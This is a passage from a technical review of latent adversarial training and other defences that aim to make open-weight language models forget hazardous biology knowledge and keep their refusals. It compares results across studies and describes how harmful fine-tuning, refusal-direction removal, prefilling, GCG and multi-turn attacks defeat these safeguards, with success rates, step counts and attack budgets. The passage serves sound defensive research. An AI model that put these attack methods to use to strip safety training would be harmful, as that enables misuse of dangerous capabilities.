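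The discrepancy matters little, because their shortest attack was already very effective. It was a single step on 64 passages from ordinary biology papers outside the set to be forgotten. For six of the eight methods, biology accuracy rose by more than 25 points. As in the 2024 relearning test, such a quick recovery means that the models still had much of the knowledge. The attack also takes only one forward and one backward pass, compared with at least 5,120 forward passes for GCG.

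TAR was the only method that resisted fine-tuning, with a final accuracy of 0.36. But the model's MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, making it useless for ordinary work, so Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable".

### Why LAT helped RMU in 2024 but not in 2025

In 2024 tests on Zephyr-7B, adding LAT to RMU lowered biology accuracy by about seven points, both before and after relearning. In tests on Llama-3, it raised accuracy by six to seven points. Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results, but no published experiment isolates the effect of each one.

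The settings seem the most likely cause. Che and colleagues list the same three trained layers, learning rate, batch size, steering strength and weight on the text to be kept for RMU with and without LAT. They don't list the adversary's perturbation budget, perturbed layer or number of inner steps. They did tune their methods, but for gradual progress across the eight checkpoints as well as a high final score. In the 2024 runs, an overly strong adversary could keep RMU from unlearning anything. A milder version of that problem would produce a model like Che's, with weaker unlearning and slightly less damage.

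The base model could contribute to this, since a budget that suits Zephyr may be too large for Llama-3. The two groups also used different data to preserve general ability. Che and colleagues used only encyclopaedia text, while Sheshadri and colleagues added the Alpaca instructions.

The choice of checkpoint can explain only part of the difference. Che and colleagues picked the LAT checkpoint with the best balance of unlearning and usefulness, so another may have had lower biology accuracy. But none of the eight had an unlearning score better than 0.73, so none did better overall than the one they picked.

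A difference of six or seven points in either direction could also come from variation between runs. Che and colleagues report one training run per method without error bars, and the standard errors in the 2024 experiment were large.

In both experiments, LAT hardly changed how much the attacker regained. In Llama-3, the best tampering attack raised the score by 31 points for RMU and 32 for RMU with LAT. The 2024 relearning attack on biology also raised the scores with and without LAT by almost the same amount. LAT did change the score before the attack, for better in one experiment and for worse in the other. A developer considering LAT for unlearning should therefore train the model with and without it, and should not expect the LAT version to recover more slowly.

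### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

If fine-tuning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. They varied only which documents they removed from the training data.

A large Llama model extracted technical terms from the WMDP papers to build the filter's blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% to 9% of the total. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A weaker filter used the same blocklist for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text, it passed flagged documents to a small classifier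 that could let harmless ones through.

Even the most compute-intensive filtering setup added less than 1% to training compute. The main drawback is that filtering has to happen before training, so a developer with a finished model would have to train a new one from scratch.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, because circuit breaking had done best in Che's tests. They also tried circuit breaking with LAT, citing the modest improvement in tamper resistance that Sheshadri and colleagues had reported. The LAT version used adversaries at six layers, from 5 to 30, and four inner steps per weight update. They did not train a model with LAT alone, so the study can show only what LAT adds to circuit breaking.

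The researchers measured biology knowledge with a multiple-choice test and a cloze test. The multiple-choice test omits WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The cloze test never shows the options together, and is scored by which answer the model gives the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page accompanying the released models, gives the scores before any attack. The general ability score is the average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

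| Training data | Added defence | Biology, multiple choice (%) | Biology, cloze (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| | Circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 54.1 |
| | Circuit breaking with LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 56.4 |
| Strong filter | None | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| | Circuit breaking | 25.0 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| | Circuit breaking with LAT | 27.8 | 24.0 | 56.6 |
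| Weaker filter | None | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| | Circuit breaking | 25.5 | 26.8 | 56.5 |
| | Circuit breaking with LAT | 30.0 | 23.9 | 58.0 |

On the unfiltered model, LAT improved circuit breaking on both biology tests. On the filtered models, it improved the cloze scores by 2 to 3 points but worsened the multiple-choice scores by 3 to 4.5 points. The differences are small, and two developers who each used only one of the tests could reach opposite conclusions.

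General ability was 1.5 to 4 points higher with LAT in all three cases. The difference was clearest on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where circuit breaking reduced the strongly filtered model's score from 55.9% to 48.0%, while the LAT version scored 56.2%. There is no obvious reason why training against an adversary would preserve more of a model's ability, so other differences between the training runs may be responsible.

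### Where LAT helped circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues found the two versions of circuit breaking about equally good overall, but the LAT version tended to resist some prompt attacks better. One of the two prompt attacks they used put 16 solved examples before the question, and the other was a version of GCG that searched for a single string to use on all questions. Filtering did better than circuit breaking against GCG on average, but worse against the solved examples.

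They also attacked the activations directly, at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 30, with one perturbation that had to work on every question. On the multiple-choice test, circuit breaking with LAT resisted this attack better than filtering did, but filtering did better on the cloze test. LAT had trained the model against similar perturbations, though mostly at other layers, so an advantage here is unsurprising. The attack was still a fair test in one respect, because the perturbation had no size limit and could be larger than those allowed in training.

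Adding circuit breaking, with or without LAT, to a filtered model made it more resistant to the solved examples and to attacks on the activations. For a developer who can filter, the best use of LAT that the study supports is as an extra defense against attacks that don't change the weights.

### Fine-tuning on dangerous and harmless text

Adding LAT to circuit breaking did not make it resist fine-tuning. In the main test, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for two passes through the 24,453 WMDP papers to be forgotten, or about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice with LoRA and twice with full updates. The filtered models still resisted substantially at the end, and O'Brien and colleagues reported that these models outperformed existing post-training defences by more than a factor of ten.

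Another version of the attack trained the models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but both versions of circuit breaking soon stopped working on the unfiltered models. Those models had therefore kept the knowledge, and ordinary further training was enough to bring it back. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could accidentally remove the safeguard.

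Ten thousand steps is a long attack by the standards of this research but not for a determined attacker, since each run took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable training data may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. They leave open how much effort a dangerous dataset would require in practice.

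The researchers also tried to strengthen the filtered models by teaching them false biology. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the WMDP papers with errors, then added the results to the last stage of training. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the models' biology scores before any attack. They found no convincing advantage over filtering alone.

Filtering may also be unsuitable for behaviour that doesn't depend on specialised facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found them not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. The researchers suspect that specialised knowledge comes from a small, removable set of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. If so, developers will still need methods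 such as refusal training and LAT for such behaviour.

### With the answer in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. They gave the models each question first alone, then with the abstract that contained the answer.

The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The models with circuit breaking, with or without LAT, did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of text about the forbidden subject, including text in the prompt, so it helps where filtering doesn't, when the prompt supplies the information. The same effect could hinder biologists who want help reading legitimate papers.

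No defence survived the two attacks combined. Even a model that had gone through filtering, circuit breaking and LAT answered the questions when the researchers fine-tuned it and then gave it the abstract. The combination works because fine-tuning removes the disruption and the abstract supplies the missing knowledge.

How much this matters depends on how the developer releases the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not gain much from having a model read it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, its ability to use supplied text could even be an advantage, because the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers.

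### Retests in 2026

Tampering studies from 2026 tested many of the same defences but left out LAT. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and counted the steps a model needed to exceed 60% on WMDP biology. All the models in the table are versions of Llama-3.1-8B except the filtered one, which comes from *Deep Ignorance*. NPO with SAM is the method that looks for flat regions of the loss.

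| Model | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | Not within 510 | 40 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | About 300 | 33 | 23 |
| NPO | Not within 510 | 66 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | Not within 510 | 73 | 63 |
| TAR | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 |
| Strong filter | Not tested | Not tested | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, most defences looked durable. At five times that rate, RMU and circuit breaking lasted only 3 to 10 steps longer than a model with no unlearning. The sharpness-aware version of NPO did slightly better than plain NPO, but also failed within 73 steps. An attack with a badly chosen learning rate can make almost any defence look strong, so a claim that LAT slows relearning would need testing at several learning rates too.

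The filtered model also passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate, far sooner than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* would suggest. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, it had not passed 60% within 510 steps. The two papers' results are hard to compare because Rosati and colleagues apparently trained on WMDP questions instead of papers and did not remove the questions a model can answer from the options alone. Some of the improvement may therefore be better guessing. Even so, the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured applies to one kind of attack and is not a general limit on how fast a filtered model can learn.

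Experiments on smaller models support the same conclusion. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to one billion parameters on data filtered to remove medical text. They then measured how much text from PubMed, a medical research database, a model needed to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest model needed only 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone, and 0.15 million with RMU added after training.

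Their own method raised it to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much as filtering alone. It takes one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, so it suppresses medical knowledge while the model is still learning. The advantage over filtering was about threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. But two million tokens is still a small dataset, and predicting medical text is an easier goal for an attacker than answering expert questions.

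Resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Rosati and colleagues increased some of the numbers that determine how strongly a layer stretches its input, then added layers that cancelled the change. The model's outputs stayed practically the same, but fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates broke down. An attacker who knows about the change can merge the layers again, and Rosati and colleagues prove that attackers can defeat a broad class of such methods by making the model larger. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly argues that two models can hold the same information and still differ in how fast they recover. Slower relearning alone would therefore not be enough to confirm the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a capability.

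Other new unlearning methods lack a direct comparison with LAT. Easley and Farquhar compare theirs with gradient difference and RMU, and mention targeted LAT only as related work. They object that LAT assumes the dangerous internal states lie within a ball around the normal ones. Their own adversary does not have this limit because it retrains the first third of the model's layers to find new ways to produce the bad behaviour. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compares its method with sharpness-aware training instead.

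The overview *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) still describes current unlearning methods as vulnerable to a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning. It notes that adversarial defences each train against a narrow class of tampering, and suggests training against a more varied set, for longer or during pretraining. Such a set could include attacks that perturb activations as well as attacks that change the weights.

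## Fine-tuning that strips refusals from a model

A chat model that refuses a harmful request could usually answer it, so an attacker mainly needs to train away the refusal. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that pretraining gives models broad knowledge relevant to harmful tasks. This should make the attack easier than fine-tuning a model to recover unlearned knowledge, which the developer has at least tried to remove.

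Someone who downloads open weights can choose the data, the learning rate and the length of training, and can start again as often as they like. A customer of a fine-tuning service only uploads data. The provider does the training, so it can screen the data, limit the number of steps and repair the model afterwards. With open weights the provider can do none of this, so any protection, such as LAT, has to be in the model before release.

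### From activations to weights

As with relearning, a small weight change acts like an activation perturbation, but fine-tuning also affects tokens that LAT does not perturb. In Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training, the adversary perturbs only the prompt, whereas fine-tuning a layer also changes its activations at every token of the answer. LAT might therefore fail to preserve refusals even when fine-tuning stays within the perturbation budget used in training.

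A firm refusal doesn't slow the first steps of the attacker's fine-tuning either. The attacker minimises −log P(r | x), where r is the harmful answer to prompt x. At each token of r, the gradient of this loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives the token. The gradient is therefore largest in magnitude when p is close to zero, which is when the model refuses most firmly.

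The two-number model from the section on setting up a run shows the difference. Its activations are h = (2, 0), and it refuses with probability σ(w·h). Suppose an attacker fine-tunes w towards compliance, using the defender's learning rate of 1.

| Weights at release | Refusal probability at release | After one attack step | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), no LAT | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| (1.46, 0.75), after one LAT step | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

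A latent adversary with a budget of 1 could lower the LAT-trained model's logit by at most 1.64. The first fine-tuning step lowers it by 3.80, and after the second step the benefit of LAT is almost gone. The example shows why the training budget doesn't limit an attacker who can fine-tune the model, but it can't be used to predict how long the benefit would last in a real network, which has far more weights and needs smaller steps.

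### Nine refusal-trained versions of Llama-3

Che and colleagues ran a jailbreak experiment alongside their unlearning tests. They attacked nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the same 11 ways to try to make them comply with harmful requests. One version was robust-llama3-8b-instruct, the targeted LAT model that Sheshadri's group released. Another was that group's control model, which had refusal training without LAT. The rest were Meta's original, two community models with extra refusal training, DeRTa, a circuit-breaking model, a refusal version of TAR, and an "uncensored" model trained to comply with everything.

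The harmful fine-tuning attacks were short, with 16 or 64 examples and 2 to 16 steps. The examples were held-out pairs of requests and compliant answers from the data Sheshadri's group prepared for LAT. The test is somewhat narrow because the LAT model had been trained to refuse requests of the same kind, which, if anything, should have favoured LAT.

Fine-tuning overcame refusals in all the safety-trained models, LAT included. It was among the most effective attacks, along with Cascade, a proprietary attack by Haize Labs that spreads a request over several turns. On eight of the nine models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning raised compliance more than the best of the five single-turn prompt attacks. The exception was the uncensored model, which had few refusals to remove.

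Che and colleagues describe LAT and circuit breaking as the state-of-the-art methods for making open-weight models resist jailbreaks. Their result is consistent with that description, since a model can be hard to jailbreak with a single prompt and still lose its refusals after a few training steps. They did not tune the attacks separately for each model, so the experiment can show that every defence fails but is less suited to ranking them.

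### Twenty-one models and a search for the best attack

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, searched for strong attack settings on each model. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters under nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, an automated search ran 40 trials with different learning rates, prompt formats and training lengths of up to 1,024 steps. It picked the trial with the highest StrongReject score (from 0 to 1) among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

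The limit on lost ability matters because an attack can look successful even when it has badly damaged the model. Without the limit, the search on Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning chose a version whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but would be little help with them.

Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material. The scores are averages over the 21 models.

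| Attack | What the training data contains | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Harmful answers, with a framing that sets helpfulness against caution | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 0.81 |
| Backdoor | Harmful answers that follow a trigger | 0.79 |
| Multilingual | Harmful answers in French | 0.76 |
| Style modulation | Harmful answers, with an instruction about style | 0.76 |

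Two more attacks fine-tune on harmless passages from books, to imitate a developer who accidentally damages a model's refusals while adapting it. The ninth attack perturbs the embeddings and does not change the weights. It most resembles LAT's training, but it had a comparatively mild effect on all models with seven or eight billion parameters. It was also the only attack that ran with fixed settings, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as fine-tuning.

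#### The LAT model beside the other defences

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose developers had released the weights. Their defenses were LAT, circuit breaking, TAR, ReFAT (which removes the refusal direction during training) and CRL (which is related to circuit breaking and groups the activations on harmful prompts together). The refusal column shows how often each model still refused after the malicious attacks.

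| Defence | Worst-case harmfulness | Refusals after malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 10% | about 45% |
| LAT | above 0.74 | about 9–13% | at least 40% |
| Circuit breaking | above 0.74 | about 9–13% | at least 40% |
| ReFAT | above 0.74 | about 9–13% | at least 40% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 9–13% | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 38% | 18% |

After tampering, the LAT model refused about as rarely as the model with no added defence. Hossain and colleagues name only CRL and TAR as partial exceptions to the general failure of these defences. The CRL model did better than the undefended model only after harmless fine-tuning, when its average harmfulness was 0.26 compared with 0.35. Under the malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85. These revised scores give little support to an earlier summary of the benchmark, dated February 2026 on FAR.AI's page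 for Saad Hossain, which called CRL the strongest of these defences under its other name, Triplet.

Hossain and colleagues don't name the LAT checkpoint they used, so it is not entirely clear which model this was. They credit it to the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues and cite Sheshadri's paper elsewhere. Casper's experiments used Llama-2 as the chat model, while Sheshadri's group released LAT versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The benchmark therefore very probably used one of Sheshadri's models, most likely the one that Che and colleagues tested. Casper is also a co-author of the benchmark, which makes a mix-up over the weights unlikely. If this identification is right, the result concerns targeted LAT, the version that defends better against text jailbreaks.

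A weak model can also get a lower harmfulness score than a strong one without refusing more often, because StrongReject marks down vague or unconvincing answers. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the eight-billion-parameter version 0.84, but their refusal rates were almost the same. The refusal rate is therefore a better guide than the harmfulness score to whether LAT preserved the behaviour it had trained.

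In a preliminary test, a larger model resisted the attack no better. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 64 examples from Sheshadri's data brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model.

### Vaccine, or latent perturbation aimed at fine-tuning

LAT's developers designed their refusal training with prompts in mind, so its failure here leaves open whether a latent adversary could do better if somebody built it for this threat. Tiansheng Huang, Sihao Hu and Ling Liu tried this in 2024 with Vaccine. It trains a model to refuse while an adversary perturbs its hidden embeddings, which in this context means the activations throughout the network and not only the token embeddings. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give a general formula that covers Vaccine and several related defences:

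$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

L_align is small when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones, L_c measures lost capability, and λ is the weight on L_c. Δ is the set of perturbations the adversary may use. Writing θ + δ is shorthand, since δ changes the activations in Vaccine but the weights in some other methods. Vaccine's adversary only tries to raise the loss, so the method closely resembles untargeted LAT.

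The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning works by disturbing the model's activations, so an attacker should need more training to remove refusals from a model that has learned to refuse despite such disturbances. T-Vaccine, a later version of Vaccine by Guozhi Liu and others, perturbs only some layers. It selects them by the size of their gradients on harmful data, on the view that layers with larger gradients matter more for safety.

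#### Results under mild and strong attacks

T-Vaccine's published results come from a mild attack in which 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. After fine-tuning, 15.0% of Llama-2-7B's answers were harmful, and its accuracy on the fine-tuning task was 92.4%. Hossain and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured 7% harmful answers and 91.2% accuracy, so the original finding replicates under the same conditions.

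Under their stronger, malicious attacks, by contrast, average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B and its chat version was still at least 0.70. T-Vaccine had also severely damaged the models before any attack, cutting MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09. The chat model copied examples from the prompt, stopped before giving an answer, or refused harmless questions. Hossain and colleagues used T-Vaccine's default settings, and they note that the original tests measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on a task. Those tests would not have shown the damage to a developer who meant to release the model without that fine-tuning.

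Vaccine had a modest effect when another group used it as a baseline. In *AntiDote* (2026), Sanyal, Ray and Mandal fine-tuned ten models on data that was one-fifth harmful. Vaccine reduced the share of harmful outputs by 5 to 7 percentage points, for example from 38.1% to 31.8% on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Putting the adversary in the weights

If the attacker changes weights, the adversary used in training can change them too. TAR (tampering attack resistance) does this by simulating the attack. In each round of training, it copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for several steps, and measures how badly the copy now behaves. It then updates the original so that the fine-tuned copy would behave better:

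$$L_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]$$

L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which for refusals is a DPO loss computed on the attacked model. A separate loss on ordinary data is meant to keep the model useful. A LAT adversary typically takes 8 or 16 passes to find its perturbation, while the original TAR code runs 64 optimiser steps for each simulated attack.

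*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Rishub Tamirisa and others, reported that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, tested with 28 adversaries. The abstract of the version published at ICLR in 2025 refers to hundreds of steps. According to Zloczower and colleagues, a team led by Xiangyu Qi overturned conclusions about TAR by changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the fine-tuning data.

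TAR still did best of the five released defences in the benchmark of Hossain and colleagues. Its advantage looks larger under a second grader, a small model fine-tuned for grading, which gave it an average harmfulness of 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. But the released TAR model had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. Regrading answers that lost marks only for leaving out the option letter raised the score from 18% to 24%, still far below the undefended model's 45%. When Hossain and colleagues trained new TAR models with the default settings, average harmfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and not at all on the other two models.

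#### An adversary that writes weight patches

AntiDote replaces TAR's simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network, called a hypernetwork. This network reads the model's activations on a harmful prompt and produces a LoRA patch, a small change to the weights designed to make the model comply. The two then take turns. With the model frozen, the hypernetwork learns to write more damaging patches. With the hypernetwork frozen, the model learns to refuse while a patch is in place. If H is the patch, c the refusal and r the harmful answer, the model's loss is

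$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\log\sigma\big(\log P_{\theta+H}(c\mid x) - \log P_{\theta+H}(r\mid x)\big)$$

and the hypernetwork minimises the same expression with c and r exchanged. This is close to the DPO version of LAT, with a weight patch where LAT has an activation perturbation. The model learns its ordinary tasks with the patch removed, just as the benign term in LAT uses no perturbation. Producing a patch takes one pass through a fairly small network, so AntiDote avoids most of the computation that TAR spends on simulated attacks.

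Sanyal and colleagues report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences over 52 attacks and reduced ability by less than 0.5%. The attacks included jailbreak prompts, latent manipulation and weight changes. The next table shows the percentage of harmful outputs from four of the ten models after fine-tuning on the data that was one-fifth harmful. Booster, the strongest competitor, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the model for how much that step helps the attacker.

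| Model | No special defence | Vaccine | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 31.8 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 32.7 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.8 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 37.1 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

These are large reductions, and AntiDote beats Booster on nine of the ten models, though often narrowly. It is doubtful whether the reductions mean much for open weights, because Booster does almost as well here but fails under stronger attacks. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, average harmfulness with Booster came within 0.04 of the level with no defense on both chat models. Someone who has downloaded a model has no reason to dilute harmful data with four times as much harmless data. Until another group attacks AntiDote at full strength, its lead over Booster is weak evidence that it would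 withstand such an attack.

#### Where a milder attack is realistic

Diluted data better represents a fine-tuning service, where a customer might hide a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones. Hossain and colleagues also tried such an attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and searched for the defence settings that worked best against it. With those settings, Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A simplified TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher under every configuration of these two defences.

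Such a defence may therefore really help a provider that limits training and screens data, though the model loses some ability. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points when tuned and by 14 with its default settings. The experiment did not include LAT, so a provider would have to run the comparison itself.

### When the attacker keeps training

An attacker with the weights can also train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues examined 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and argue that all of them prepare the model for only a limited version of the attack. In the formula above, training protects the model only against perturbations inside Δ. TAR and Booster protect it against the short attacks that they simulate. After release, the attacker can exceed those limits, and the defender can't respond. LAT has the same form, with a ball around the normal activations as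 Δ, though it was not one of the 15 defences examined.

Six of the defences, including Vaccine and Booster, were each built on four chat models. Each defended model was then fine-tuned on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates, giving 72 runs. The undefended models were fine-tuned in the same way. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongReject scale.

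That count is weak evidence of failure on its own, because it includes a rise of only 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at the same stage of training as in the undefended model, so any delay was often short.

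Outcomes varied between defences and models, as four runs at the highest learning rate show. CTRAP trains a model to break down if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. VAA perturbs the weights during training and focuses on the safety examples the model currently handles worst.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 0.451 → 0.537 |
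| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | Peak of 0.363, 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The Vaccine run had the worst outcome for a defender, because the attacker ended up with a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one released. VAA resisted the attack throughout on Zephyr, but the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. On Qwen3 with VAA, the attacker failed to get a useful model mainly because capability collapsed during the attack. That may count as a success against misuse, but it would also worry anyone who wants to fine-tune the model for legitimate purposes.

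The curves are consistent with training carrying a model out of its protected region, but they don't prove it because they measure harmfulness and capability, not how far the activations or weights moved. Each run also used a single random seed, and all the runs used the same dataset. The warm-up was longer than it would be in a short attack, so the early checkpoints can't show how few steps an attacker needs. Still, a developer who sees a defence hold for 100 steps should keep testing. For this reason, *TamperTest*, another benchmark, tracks safety and capability throughout fine-tuning.

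### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

A defence built against fine-tuning can also fail against attacks that don't train the model. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two such attacks, prefilling the start of the reply and removing the refusal direction (sometimes called abliteration). SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, by training the model so that the gradients on harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

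| Test set | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |

SEAM gives almost no protection against refusal removal because its defense depends on the attacker taking gradient steps, which this attack does not use. The model still contains the harmful knowledge from pretraining and a refusal signal that an attacker can find and delete. The success rates favor the attacker because a request counts as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack works, but ten well-chosen variants achieved about 85% of the full effect on average.

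TAR resists refusal removal better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives two different success rates for the attack on a third test set, HarmBench. The main results put it at 33%, while the analysis of smaller numbers of attempts gives 77% for the full attack. Kuo and colleagues propose adding refusal removal to the training of such defences, and report that this lowers the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

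ReFAT trains a model against refusal removal, but after the malicious attacks in Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, the ReFAT model refused no more often than an undefended one. Someone releasing a LAT model with open weights can therefore expect attackers to have a choice of methods, and LAT's training perturbations don't closely match any of the methods that worked best.

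## Checking whether a defence worked

A low attack success rate may mean that the model resists attack, but it may also mean that the attack was weak, the grader missed harmful replies, or the model no longer gives useful replies to anyone. A developer can decide who the attacker is, then rule out the other three explanations one at a time.

### The attacker's access, knowledge and budget

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers by what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send prompts, and sees either the probabilities of the possible next tokens or just the finished text. Open-weight models need one more level of access, because anyone who downloads one can also change it.

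A result is hard to use if readers don't know what access the attacker had to the model. In the unlearning tests by Che and colleagues, the circuit-breaking model scored 28% on biology under the best prompt attack and 66% under the best tampering attack. The 28% is the relevant figure for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, but if the company publishes the weights, attackers can tamper with them and the 66% applies.

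Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, which guards against hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it. LAT has no hidden mechanism to discover, but an attacker who knows that its training used single requests can start with long conversations.

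How much data and computing power the attacker has matters just as much. O'Brien and colleagues compared the largest fine-tuning attacks in papers on recovering biology knowledge. Sheshadri's group used 2 examples and 20 steps, while O'Brien's attack used 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps. A claim that LAT resists relearning means little without these numbers. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power, because they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in 24 hours.

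### Attacks that played no part in training

*MixAT* (2025) retested several defences, including a version of Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2. The GCG attack, which R2D2 uses in training, never succeeded against this model, but persuasive rewordings of the same requests succeeded 65% of the time, a weakness that testing with GCG alone would not have revealed.

LAT trains a model on perturbed activations, so none of the text attacks used to test the model were part of that training. A developer who runs several attacks also has to decide how to combine the results. An attacker needs only one method to work, which an average doesn't reflect, so *MixAT* also counts the requests on which at least one attack succeeded. The attacks in the next table include direct requests, GCG, PAIR and jailbreaks written by people.

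| Model | Training | Most successful single attack | At least one of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| | LAT, released model | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| | LAT, reproduced for the paper | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100% | 100% |
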